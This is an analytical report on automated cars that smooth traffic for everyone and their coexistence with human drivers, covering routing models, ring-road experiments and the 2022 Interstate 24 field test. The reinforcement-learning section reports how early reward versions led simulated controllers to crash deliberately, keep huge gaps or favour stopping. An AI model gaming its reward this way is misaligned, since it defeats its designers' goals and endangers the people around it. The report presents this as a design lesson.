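# Whether system-optimizing AI agents can coexist safely with humans who must predict them

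## The question and the terms it needs

Mixed autonomy describes a system in which automated agents and people act side by side and affect one another's outcomes. Roads are the best-studied case. Most automated agents serve whoever owns or uses them, but some are meant to improve the total outcome for everyone in the system, even when this makes their own outcomes worse. The people around such an agent have not agreed to do the same. They look after their own trips and have to guess what the agent will do next from what they can see of it. Whether a minority of these agents can operate safely among them depends partly on engineering and partly on human behavior.

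On the morning of November 16, 2022, a Toyota RAV4 drove toward Nashville in heavy traffic on Interstate 24. Its speed was controlled by experimental software designed to calm stop-and-go waves, the bands of slow or stopped cars that travel backwards through dense traffic, often with no obstacle causing them. Alexandre Bayen, one of the engineers behind the test, told Fortune (2022) that people produce these waves by braking slightly too late, which forces the next driver to brake harder. When the car in front speeds up again, drivers instinctively rush to fill the gap, which restarts the cycle. The RAV4 instead held a steadier speed and let the gap ahead of it grow and shrink. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that the variance in speed among the cars up to 400 meters behind the RAV4 was 52% lower than among the cars ahead.

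The driver directly behind knew none of this and saw only a car that wasn't closing the gap ahead, which could mean that it was hesitating, broken or helping. A fault was a realistic guess, because the radar lost the car ahead several times during the experiment. If the software had kept using the last reading, the RAV4 could have settled below the speed of the traffic, with a gap too long for the radar to find the leader again. Hayat and colleagues avoided this by having the software assume a steadily growing gap, so that the car would speed up until the signal returned. From behind, though, a gap that absorbs a wave looks the same as one caused by a lost signal. Members of the team acknowledged in INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) that large gaps could anger other drivers or let other cars cut in.

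### Three kinds of agent

A self-interested agent minimizes only its own cost, such as travel time. Models of traffic usually treat human drivers this way. A fleet-optimizing agent serves only the joint interest of its own group. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) gives ride-hailing services and navigation apps as likely examples. Their operators may send some customers by slower roads to reduce the average travel time of all their customers. A system-optimizing agent counts everyone's cost, including its own.

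*Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-route model that shows how differently the three act. A thousand drivers cross a river each morning. The short route takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars, while the long one takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. The travel time on each route is t₀(1 + (q/Q)²), where t₀ is the time on an empty road, q the number of cars and Q the capacity. If 660 drivers take the short route and 340 the long one, the trip takes about 13.7 minutes on the short route and 17.7 on the long one. Not everyone switches to the faster route, because drivers' choices in the model also depend on personal preferences. One more car adds about 1.6 seconds to every trip on the short route and about 1 second to every trip on the long one.

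A self-interested car takes the short route, which is 4 minutes faster. A car on that route delays the other drivers by a combined 660 × 1.6 seconds, or about 17 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes on the long route. A system-optimizing car therefore takes the long route, adding 4 minutes to its own trip but saving the other drivers about 12 minutes in total.

The operator's choice of routes depends on the fleet's size, because the operator counts only the delay to the fleet's own cars. With 100 fleet cars on the short route, each one adds a total of 2.6 minutes of delay to the others in the fleet. That is less than the 4 minutes it saves by taking the short route, so the operator keeps them all there. With 200 cars, each one adds 5.3 minutes, and the operator starts moving some to the long route. As a side effect, this also reduces the delay for other drivers.

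If a road carrying F cars takes d(F) minutes, and each further car adds d′(F) to that time, then a self-interested agent compares roads by d(F), a fleet with f cars on the road by d(F) + f·d′(F), and a system-optimizing agent by d(F) + F·d′(F). Toso and colleagues derive the rule for fleets, and Yi and Wei (2026) derive the one for system-optimizing cars in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*. A fleet that owns every car on the road has f = F, so its interest is the same as everyone's. The simulations of Jamróz and colleagues fit this rule. In them, a small fleet sends all its cars by the short route if it serves itself and by the long route if it serves everyone. As the self-serving fleet grows to include every car, its split between the routes approaches the best one for the whole town.

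Many agents will fall between these types. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models cars that weigh their own interest against the general welfare, on a scale from purely selfish to fully altruistic.

The distinctions matter because much of the evidence that people cite for one kind of agent concerns another, and the labels make this easy to miss. In Jamróz and colleagues' paper, "selfish" cars minimize the travel time of their whole fleet, and "altruistic" ones minimize the travel time of human drivers only. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which has the same five authors, a selfish car minimizes its own travel time and an altruistic one minimizes everyone's. Yi and Wei also use "altruistic" for cars that minimize everyone's travel time. Results on "altruistic" cars from the three papers therefore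 concern two different objectives.

Summaries of the field can also make findings about different effects look contradictory. The literature review in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) compares studies of coordinated fleets and cars that damp traffic waves with studies that found extra travel and an uneven distribution of vehicles, and calls the findings contrasting. They may not conflict, since a car can smooth the traffic behind it and still lead its owner to make more trips.

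In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with an automated share of 40%. The automated share is the fraction of the population made up of automated agents, which traffic researchers call the penetration rate. Other people's trips became 1.7% longer. The automated cars in the simulation were self-interested, so the result is no evidence against system-optimizing ones.

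### Two roads, people only

Even without automation, people who each choose well for themselves can do badly as a group. The standard illustration comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, whose original 1920 passage is reprinted in McDonald (2013), *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. The passage describes carts on two roads, without giving any numbers. Pigou observed that moving a few carts off the crowded road could greatly ease the trip for those who stayed on it, while barely slowing traffic on the other. He used the example in an argument about taxing certain industries. The argument turned out to be wrong, and he dropped the example from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

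In the modern version, one road always takes 1 hour. The other road's travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it and a full hour if they all do. As long as anyone remains on the first road, the second is faster, so people keep switching until everyone is on the second road and takes 1 hour. This is the user equilibrium, the state in which no traveler can shorten their own trip by changing route.

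Now let x be the fraction of drivers on the variable road. The average trip takes

(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²

hours, which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¾. Half the drivers take an hour, half take 30 minutes, and the average falls from 60 minutes to 45. This is the system optimum, the assignment of travelers to routes that makes total travel time as small as possible. Nobody's trip is longer than it was at the user equilibrium. Still, the arrangement does not hold by itself, because everyone on the fixed road can see a road that takes half as long. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, draws the general lesson that planners cannot rely on travelers to minimize congestion by acting independently, even though each minimizes his or her own time.

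The ratio between the two totals, here 1 to ¾, or 4/3, is called the "price of anarchy." It also limits how much a system-optimizing agent could achieve by choosing routes. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 on any network where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, according to lecture notes from Georgia Tech. On such networks, even perfect coordination of every driver cannot cut total travel time by more than a quarter, and a small minority of agents can be expected to save less. Where congestion sets in more steeply, the loss from self-interest, and therefore the possible gain from coordination, can be much larger.

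### What safe coexistence requires

A lower total is not enough to call the arrangement safe. Three further conditions seem necessary.

When one car brakes, the drop in speed must not grow as it passes to the cars behind. Traffic engineers call this string stability. Human drivers in dense traffic often fail to maintain it, as experiments on a ring-shaped track have shown, so an automated agent should be judged by whether it damps or amplifies the disturbances that reach it.

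People must not end up worse off than they were before the agents arrived. Averages can hide a failure to meet this condition. In the Ingolstadt simulation, travel times improved by 0.5% across all cars, but they improved by 3.7% for automated cars and worsened by 1.7% for human drivers. When Psarou and colleagues made each automated car also count part of the delay it caused to others, the overall improvement rose to 0.9%, yet people's trips were still 1.1% longer than before automation. These effects are small and come from a simulation, but they are consistent with the scenario that worries the designers of COeXISTENCE, the European research project described in CORDIS's *Winning the urban mobility game with AI*. In that scenario, machines improve the performance of the whole system but leave people with longer trips, higher prices or pressure to change their habits.

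The last condition is that people's wrong guesses about an agent must not cause serious harm. This is weaker than requiring people to always guess right. A driver who mistakes the RAV4 for a broken car and changes lanes loses very little, but one who accelerates because they expect it to close the gap could hit it. The condition therefore depends on both how often people misjudge the agent and how much harm each mistake does. Two properties of the agent affect how often people misjudge it. Predictability is how closely its behavior matches what an observer who knows its goal expects, and legibility is how quickly and surely an observer who does not know the goal can work it out.

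An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The RAV4 damped the wave behind it, but we cannot infer from speed variance what the drivers behind it believed, or whether the ones who cut in were taking a risk.

### The optimistic argument

The hopeful view is that a few well-designed agents can improve a system without anyone else having to change. CIRCLES, the university consortium that ran the Nashville test, estimates that calming waves in real traffic could save 10% or more of the energy used, according to CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)*. The argument needs five premises to extend from wave-calming cars to AI agents generally.

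1. A small share of agents acting for the whole improves outcomes. The drop in speed variance on Interstate 24 is evidence for this, though it comes from a single car on a single morning, and smoother traffic is not the same thing as shorter trips or less fuel.

2. A small share does not make outcomes worse. This may look like the first premise over again, but an agent that helps on one road network can do damage on another. Yi and Wei derive conditions under which system-optimizing cars lower total travel time, conditions under which they raise it, and conditions under which they change nothing.

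3. People can predict the agents at an acceptable cost in performance. There is an obvious tension here. A car that always closed up to the one ahead would surprise nobody, and it would pass the wave straight on. The Nashville team adjusted its software daily in response to its drivers' comments, to make the cars' behavior more "socially acceptable," which suggests that the best setting for traffic flow and the best setting for human company were not the same.

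4. The gains survive once people adapt to the agents or take advantage of them. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) lists the response of human drivers among the key difficulties in predicting any benefit. Many models leave it out. Psarou and colleagues, for instance, switch off human learning once the automated cars arrive, so the people in their Ingolstadt go on choosing routes from habits formed before automation. Akman and colleagues do let people start learning again after the cars have trained. Neither design includes a driver who works out that the car ahead will always yield and cuts in front of it every morning.

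5. Markets and organizations resemble traffic in the respects that matter. On a road, everyone's loss comes in the same unit, minutes, and an engineer can add the minutes up. Most drivers want roughly the same thing, and a car can do only so much to the cars around it. If a trading agent or an office assistant is to act "for the whole," somebody first has to decide what the whole is and whose losses count, and the people affected may have good reasons to disagree.

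## How one controlled car can calm a ring of human drivers

The cleanest evidence that one agent can improve a whole system comes from an experiment in Arizona in which about twenty cars drove in a circle. The track had one lane, no junctions and no obstacles, so any stop-and-go waves had to come from the drivers. Waves appeared in every run, and a single car driving by a different rule removed most of them.

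### Why waves form without an obstacle

A wave grows because drivers react late. By the time a driver responds to a slowing car ahead, the gap is already too short for their speed, so they have to go slower than that car to widen it, and the driver behind them has to slow down even more. If this repeats enough times, someone has to stop. Cars leave the jam at the front and join it at the back, so it moves backwards along the road.

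The optimal velocity model turns this into an equation. Each driver has a desired speed that depends on the gap to the car ahead, and keeps correcting toward it. In the version that Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, use, the driver's acceleration is

α · (V(s) − v) + β · (u − v)

where s is the gap, v the driver's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead and V(s) the desired speed at that gap. The sensitivity α measures how hard the driver corrects a wrong speed. The correction takes roughly 1/α seconds, and this is where the delay enters. The other coefficient, β, measures how strongly the driver reacts to the car ahead pulling away or getting closer.

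Cui, Seibold and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, work out what happens to a small, regular wobble in speed as it passes from one car to the next. For this model, the following car repeats the wobble multiplied by a factor G, where

G² = [(αV′)² + β²ω²] / [(αV′ − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²]

Here ω is how fast the wobble repeats, and V′ is the slope of V, meaning the extra speed a driver wants for each extra meter of gap. Rearranging shows that G is at most 1 when ω² + α(α + 2β − 2V′) is at least zero. For very slow wobbles ω² almost vanishes, so a long line of cars damps every wobble only if

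α + 2β ≥ 2V′

For drivers who watch only the gap, β is zero, and the slope must stay below half the sensitivity. Drivers who react strongly to the gap overshoot unless they also react fast.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, drivers want to stop at gaps up to 5 meters and to go 30 meters per second at gaps of 35 meters or more, and their desired speed follows an S-shaped curve in between. At 20 meters the desired speed is 15 meters per second and the slope of the curve is 1.57. Drivers who watched only the gap would need a sensitivity of at least 3.14, which means correcting a wrong speed in about a third of a second. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2024) uses more plausible values that work out to α = 0.6 and β = 0.9. The left side of the condition is then 2.4 and the right side is 3.14, so waves grow. The same drivers would be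 stable at gaps below about 13 meters, where traffic is slow, and above about 27 meters, where the curve flattens out.

This model has no randomness, and all its drivers are identical. Cui and colleagues point out that waves can arise even among fully predictable drivers, so predictable members don't guarantee a stable system.

Whether traffic waves form also depends on the number of drivers. *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues, 2021) simulated drivers whose parameters came from field data. A disturbance died out in about 40 seconds with three cars on the ring, but 22 cars with the same spacing and driver parameters produced stop-and-go waves.

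Whether a wave forms can also depend on how the traffic started. Huang and Hu (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, fitted a different model to the recorded movements of 22 real drivers on a ring. At some densities, smooth flow and waves were both stable in the model, so the traffic could settle into either. They also found that the wave dies out without a special car if every driver's preferred speed drops below a threshold that depends on the density. On a real road, that would mean posting an advisory speed and relying on drivers to follow it.

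### Why one car in twenty can be enough

String stability means that a wobble does not grow from car to car, so G must be at most 1 for every car and every wobble. The human drivers in these examples do not meet this condition, and one controlled car does not change how they drive.

Ending the waves on a ring requires less, however, because the human drivers can keep amplifying a disturbance if the controlled car shrinks it enough. A disturbance eventually dies out if it is smaller after each trip around the ring. If each of twenty human drivers multiplies it by 1.1, together they multiply it by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The controlled car then has to cut it to less than 1/6.7, or about 0.15, of the size at which it arrived.

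The figure of 1.1 is only illustrative. With Bahavarnia and Taha's values, G is about 1.024 for the wobble that drivers amplify most, so twenty drivers would make it 1.6 times as large. With the field-data values that Giammarino and colleagues use, G is about 1.35, and twenty drivers would make the wobble several hundred times as large. Real waves stop growing once cars come to a standstill, so the larger number is not a forecast. Still, the difference shows how much the controlled car's task depends on how the people around it drive.

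A car can damp a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. Cars in a wave go faster than average between jams and slower than average inside them. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time, with less accelerating and braking. The gap ahead of it widens when the car in front goes faster than average and narrows when that car goes slower, as happened with the RAV4 in Nashville, and the driver behind sees almost none of the wave.

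### The Arizona ring

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and other Japanese physicists had 22 people drive around a single-lane ring. Stop-and-go waves appeared without a bottleneck or lane change. The experiment showed that ordinary driving is enough to cause a jam, but it did not show how to stop one.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese ring experiment with one car controlled differently. Their ring was 260 meters around, slightly larger to make room for American cars. Experiments A and B used 21 cars and experiment C used 22. The controlled car was a self-driving research vehicle from the University of Arizona. A person always steered it, and only its speed was ever automated. University employees whose only special training was a safe-driving course drove the others.

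Each run lasted seven to ten minutes. The cars started evenly spaced, and the research car was driven like the others. Once a wave appeared, the team let it run for at least 45 seconds before changing how the research car drove. A camera at the center tracked every car, and a device plugged into each one logged its fuel use.

Experiment A used a controller called the FollowerStopper. An observer outside the car chose a desired speed, and the controller held it whenever that was safe. It measured the gap to the car ahead 30 times a second and picked a speed accordingly. With both cars going equally fast, the rule was:

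- Above 6 meters, drive at the desired speed.
- Between 6 and 5.25 meters, move gradually from the desired speed to the speed of the car ahead, if that is lower.
- Between 5.25 and 4.5 meters, move gradually from that speed down to zero.
- Below 4.5 meters, stop.

The thresholds grow when the controlled car is catching up to the car ahead. At a closing speed of 3 meters per second they become 15, 9.75 and 7.5 meters, so the controlled car starts braking much earlier. When the car ahead speeds away, the thresholds and the desired speed stay the same, whereas a human driver would rush to fill the gap.

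Experiment C used a proportional-integral controller, a common industrial type that corrects both the present error and the error built up over time. It needed no outside observer and worked as follows:

1. Average the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap of the ring. This serves as an estimate of the traffic's average speed.
2. Set a target speed. It equals the average at gaps up to 7 meters and rises with the gap, to 1 meter per second above the average at 30 meters, so that the car does not fall too far behind.
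3. At short gaps, ignore the target and match the speed of the car ahead. Beyond the safety distance, which is at least 4 meters, shift toward the target over the next 2 meters of gap.
4. At longer gaps, set the new speed halfway between the target and the previous command, to avoid abrupt changes.

Experiment B had no automatic control. One of the researchers drove the car and tried to hold a speed that an observer called out, slowing only to avoid a collision.

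### What happened to the waves

The results below compare traffic with a wave in it with the best stretch under control in the same run.

| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained human | C: proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Fuel (liters per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28.1%) |
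| Hard braking (per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

The evidence that the research car made driving smoother is strong. Fuel use, hard braking and variation in speed fell in all three runs, and the waves came back in runs A and B when the car returned to ordinary driving. That pattern would be hard to explain by drivers getting used to the track.

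The throughput numbers are much less convincing. Throughput fell slightly in C. In A, it was highest, at 2,133 cars per hour, after the team had switched the controller off, while the wave was building up again. Each average covers a minute or two, and a growing wave takes time to slow everyone down, so part of the 14.1% gain may come from when the intervals happened to begin and end.

How much the controller helped also depends on the baseline. Before the wave appeared in C, the ring carried 2,160 cars per hour and the cars used 17.7 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers. With the controller running, the ring carried 1,711 cars per hour and fuel use was 20.9 liters per 100 kilometers. The controller weakened a bad wave but did not restore the smooth traffic of the opening minutes. It also damped a second wave that formed while it was running. Stern and colleagues attribute the weaker result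 to the controller's reliance on the car's own measurements.

*Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles*, by Delle Monache, Liard and colleagues (2019), reports that fuel use fell by up to 20% in a field test with 22 human drivers and one automated car. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this is supporting evidence but not an independent replication.

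### Half a meter per second

The observer in experiment A changed the desired speed several times, and the results show how exact the setting had to be. At 6.5 meters per second the wave weakened but persisted, and throughput was 1,780 cars per hour, slightly less than with the full wave. At 7.0 the wave almost vanished. At 7.5 the controlled car nearly matched the traffic's average speed, rarely had to slow down, and produced the results in the table.

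Then the observer raised the target speed to 8.0, and the waves returned. The target was now faster than the traffic could go, so the car kept catching up with the car ahead and braking. Variation in speed rose from 0.64 to 1.56 meters per second, and hard braking from 0.12 to 2.50 events per car per kilometer. Both were still well below their levels before the controller was turned on. When the observer went back to 7.5, the waves shrank again.

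The goal and the algorithm were the same at both settings. Only the speed differed, by less than 2 kilometers per hour, about what a person might misjudge by eye. An agent designed to help the whole system therefore also needs a good estimate of the system's state. In experiment A, that estimate came from a person watching the ring, while the controller in experiment C had to make its own estimate and performed worse.

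Experiment B tested the driving rule without the automation. A researcher drove the car, aiming first for 14 miles per hour and later for 16, or 7.15 meters per second. At the higher speed, hard braking fell by about three quarters and variation in speed by half. These reductions were close to those in Experiment C, and throughput improved more than it did in C. But the FollowerStopper, at a similar setting of 7.0 meters per second, reduced the variation to 0.67, compared with 1.19 for the human driver.

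Automation helped, but a person following the rule got much of the benefit without it. The rule seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine follows it. However, this comparison rests on one run of each experiment, and the human driver had practiced a great deal and had an observer to supply the right speed. It doesn't show that ordinary commuters could do the same using only what they can see from the car.

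### What the other drivers were told

The team asked the drivers to behave as they would in rush hour and stay safe, without tailgating or passing, and to catch up whenever a gap opened. The instructions were meant to stop drivers from smoothing out the waves themselves, so that the research car would clearly be the cause of any improvement. But they probably also made the waves worse, because some people normally leave slack in heavy traffic. Starting from worse waves makes the percentage gains look larger.

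The drivers all knew that the research car would switch between human and automatic control. The team told them to concentrate on their driving and not to guess which mode the car was in. The research car would run half a car's width outside the normal path to leave room for an emergency maneuver, so the team told the driver directly behind to follow it as if it were in the same lane.

These precautions were sensible, but they removed the problem that people face around such a car on a public road. The drivers had no reason to interpret its behavior and no way to act on a wrong interpretation, except by following too closely or braking too late. They couldn't overtake it or cut in front of it, and they had little time to learn that it would leave a gap. The experiment shows that one car can damp waves among people who cooperate in this limited sense, but not whether people could predict the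 car, or would take advantage of it, if nobody told them how to behave.

Stern and colleagues name lane changes as the main difficulty on a road with several lanes. Each driver who cuts into the gap ahead of a wave-damping car may start a new wave. The car does not need to leave a large gap for long, since the gap in experiment A was no longer large once the wave had gone. On a highway, though, the car still has to get through the wave first, as happened when Hayat and colleagues tried a single controlled car in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24.

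### How far one car's influence reaches

Zheng and colleagues prove that, in the simplified equations for small disturbances, one controlled car can stabilize a ring with any number of human drivers. It cannot bring the ring to every possible state, because the gaps between cars always add up to the length of the road. To give the human drivers more room, and so let them go faster, the controlled car has to shorten its own gap.

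This limits how fast the traffic can go. With 21 cars on 260 meters, each has 12.4 meters of road. If the controlled car closed its gap completely, the other twenty would have 13 meters each. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, controlling 5% of the cars raised traffic speed by just over 6%. One car can therefore undo much of the damage from waves but can do little to improve traffic that is already smooth, and even that would require tailgating. Cui and colleagues rule this out in their analysis by having the controlled car keep the same average gap as a human driver, because a longer gap would invite people to cut in and a shorter one would seem unsafe to them.

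Cui and colleagues also heavily qualify the claim that one car can stabilize any number of drivers. A disturbance that begins just behind the controlled car has to pass through every other driver before it comes back around. The controlled car may then remove almost all of it, but can't stop it from growing along the way. If each driver multiplies the disturbance by 1.1, a disturbance of 0.1 meters per second grows to 0.7 after twenty drivers and 4.5 after forty. Real drivers create new disturbances all the time, so even a theoretically stable ring can be full of waves. From simulations with this kind of noise, Cui and colleagues estimate that one car can handle between 20 and 40 vehicles. The Arizona ring was at the bottom of that range.

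Bahavarnia and Taha find that one controlled car can stabilize many more human drivers, up to 184, while 400 drivers need three controlled cars. Their analysis leaves out noise but limits how strongly the controlled car can respond. The controller mostly holds the car's own speed, reacting to the gap and to the speed of the car ahead as little as those limits allow. This is tolerable only because the analysis covers tiny disturbances, which never bring two cars close to a collision. Bahavarnia and Taha warn of a "huge gap" between such results and real traffic. *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds that some disturbances in speed can destabilize a ring even with an automated car controlling it.

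Giammarino and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a disturbance must never grow as it passes from car to car. By their analysis, the Arizona ring under the proportional-integral controller met the weaker standard, that disturbances eventually die out, but failed the stricter one because they grew for a while first. That growth fits the small, irregular swings in speed that remained after the big waves had gone. So a ring can lose its stop-and-go waves while a driver far behind the controlled car still has to brake harder than the driver who braked first, which string stability is supposed to prevent.

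Their own improved controller did prevent it in simulation, but only when one car in four was controlled, compared with about one in twenty in Arizona. They leave open whether a better design could work with fewer controlled cars.

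## What a hundred wave-smoothing cars did on an open highway

Unlike the drivers on the Arizona ring, drivers on an open highway can change lanes, overtake and leave. The CIRCLES consortium tested wave-smoothing under these conditions over five mornings in November 2022. It sent 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, where 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025), the consortium's account of the planning, describes the test as the largest mobile traffic control experiment to date. Traffic close behind the controlled cars was smoother than traffic farther back. The fuel savings, if any, are much harder to determine.

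### A planner on a server, a controller in each car

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with two layers. A central speed planner on a server estimated the state of the traffic and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car adjusted the speed based on the target and whatever the car could sense. A person steered, as in Arizona.

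The planner replaced the observer who had called out speeds at the ring, but it had worse information. One source was INRIX, a commercial feed that gives the average speed across all lanes for each half mile or so of highway, about three minutes late. A car going 10 meters per second covers more than a mile in that time. The planner supplemented the feed with reports that the fleet's own cars sent every second. At the ring in Arizona, a target speed half a meter per second too high brought the waves back, and the planner's estimates were probably less accurate than that most of the time.

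The car's make determined what the controller could do. On the Toyota RAV4s, it could request an acceleration directly, which gave close control but bypassed the car's own safety functions, so the team had to write replacements. On the Nissan Rogues, which made up most of the fleet, and on the Cadillacs, it could change only the adaptive cruise control's maximum speed and following gap, the two settings a driver can change with buttons. The manufacturer's software handled the rest, including keeping a safe distance.

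This limitation probably made the Nissans easier to share the road with. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three gap settings were about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, as in any car with ordinary cruise control. A Nissan could still open a longer gap by setting its maximum speed below that of the traffic. After feedback from the test drivers, the team limited that setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second.

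### What the reward counted

Jang and colleagues trained the Nissans' controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. They trained it in a single-lane simulator, where a lead car replayed a real drive recorded on Interstate 24. The controlled car followed the lead car, and behind it were 24 simulated human drivers who amplified any wave that reached them.

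The team wanted to maximize the miles per gallon of all the cars together. A single reward at the end of the drive would have expressed this exactly, but it would have been too rare a signal to learn from. The team therefore calculated a reward at every time step. In the deployed version it was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃(E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n − c₄P

where the c's are weights and the terms are as follows:

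- The 1 is a fixed payment for every step that the simulation continues.
- a is the controlled car's acceleration. Squaring it makes hard braking and hard accelerating especially costly, which protects the passengers' comfort and also saves fuel.
- v − v* is the difference between the car's speed and the planner's target.
- E₁ to Eₙ are the rates at which the controlled car and the human-driven cars behind it burn fuel.
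- P equals 1 if the gap ahead is shorter or longer than the permitted range, and 0 otherwise.

Most of these terms were added because an earlier version failed without them. The first version penalized only the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration. Every step therefore lost points, and a run that ended early in a collision lost fewer than a completed one. The simulated cars crashed because doing so ended the penalties. They also left very large gaps because that saved fuel.

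The second version added the fixed reward and the penalty for gaps outside the range, but the crashes and large gaps continued. Most of the controllers trained this way made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled car, but not for the traffic as a whole.

In the third version, the reward also counted the fuel that the 24 human drivers burned. The crashes stopped, and simulated fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole platoon and by 27% for the controlled car. The new reward probably caused much of the improvement, but we can't tell how much, because the team had also lengthened the simulated runs and given the controller a history of the speeds of the car ahead.

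Even this controller kept the longest gap it could. A fixed rule made the car accelerate once the gap exceeded 120 meters or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer, and the controller stayed at that limit. The fourth version added the planner's target speed and a small penalty that grew with the gap. Gaps became reasonable, and the simulated gain for the platoon was 23%, slightly more than before. The deployed version dropped this penalty but could choose only among the three cruise-control gaps.

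Jang and colleagues give two reasons for restricting gaps. Very long gaps are not socially acceptable, and without some restriction, the cars would use the least energy by stopping, because the objective did not include people's need to get to work.

A milder form of this problem remained at the end. In simulations of free-flowing traffic, one of the last controllers cut fuel use per mile by 25 to 29%, depending on which of two planners it was paired with, but made the traffic 28 to 34% slower. The team therefore used this controller only below 60 miles per hour and a different one above that. The reward alone still did not produce acceptable behavior at every speed, and the designers had to notice this to correct it.

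The reward also includes only the fuel used by one line of cars in one lane. If a driver gets tired of following the controlled car and swerves out, the reward does not include the effect on the person who has to brake in the next lane.

### Gains in simulation

The 23% figure is near the top of a wide range. Jang and colleagues tested the deployed controller in three kinds of simulated traffic, with 4% of the cars automated. Fuel use per mile fell by 17 to 23% in traffic with a strong wave. At a bottleneck it fell by only about 3%, but 15% more cars got through. In free-flowing traffic little changed. When the lead car replayed a congested drive from Interstate 24, the cars went 9.1% farther on each gallon.

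All of these figures come from the one-lane simulator, where the human drivers follow a formula. They show that the controller can save fuel if people drive as the formula predicts, and that the saving depends heavily on the traffic.

### What the cameras recorded

*Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting et al., 2023) reports that the fleet drove 22,752 miles during the week. But it never had 100 cars smoothing traffic at once. At most 58 were controlling traffic toward Nashville at the same time, because the cars drove in loops and some were always heading in the opposite direction. On Friday between 7 and 9 a.m., automated cars made up 2.0 to 2.7% of traffic across all lanes, well below the 4% in the simulations.

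Friday was the only day of the test week when the full fleet ran with a working planner. On Monday the main fleet used ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept it off the road. The planner's server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Jang and colleagues' main analysis pools Wednesday through Friday, so it includes periods when cars may have had no up-to-date target.

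For that analysis, the researchers sorted the data from all vehicles by distance to the nearest car ahead with its wave-smoothing controller on. Each 50-meter band contained more than 2.5 million data points. The closer vehicles were behind a controlled car, the less their speed varied and the less fuel they used, but the lower their average speed was.

A second measure combines speed and acceleration. Jang and colleagues plotted speed against acceleration for vehicles going slower than 23 meters per second and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the points. The determinant of its variance matrix, which measures how widely the points spread, was 29% lower for vehicles within 300 meters of a controlled car (10.23) than for those 300 to 600 meters behind (14.40). The determinant grows with the square of the area the points cover, so that area was about 16% smaller. The result is suggestive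 at best, because it comes from one hour on Friday and a sample of one in every thousand data points.

The fuel results need more caution than the speed results. Cameras can't measure fuel use, so the team estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. The estimates are also of fuel burned over time rather than distance, and a slower car generally burns less each second even if it needs just as much to cover a mile. The cars near the front of each group were slower, so some of their apparent saving may not be a saving per mile.

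### The missing counterfactual

Measuring the fleet's effect would require data from the same Friday morning without it. Jang and colleagues say that no such data exist and that other days are no substitute, because traffic varies too much from day to day.

The paper's comparisons between days deserve little weight. On Tuesday, vehicle speeds clustered around 10 and 30 meters per second, as one would expect in stop-and-go traffic, and on Friday the clusters were less distinct. But Tuesday had bad weather, and it was not entirely free of controlled cars, since the schedule lists eight Nissans running the experimental software. The paper also describes the speeds inconsistently. According to the text, they varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but according to a caption, they were more spread out on Friday than on Tuesday.

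Sorting vehicles by distance avoids the weather problem because the near and far vehicles were on the same road on the same mornings. But the distances were not assigned at random, so the comparison could mislead in at least two ways.

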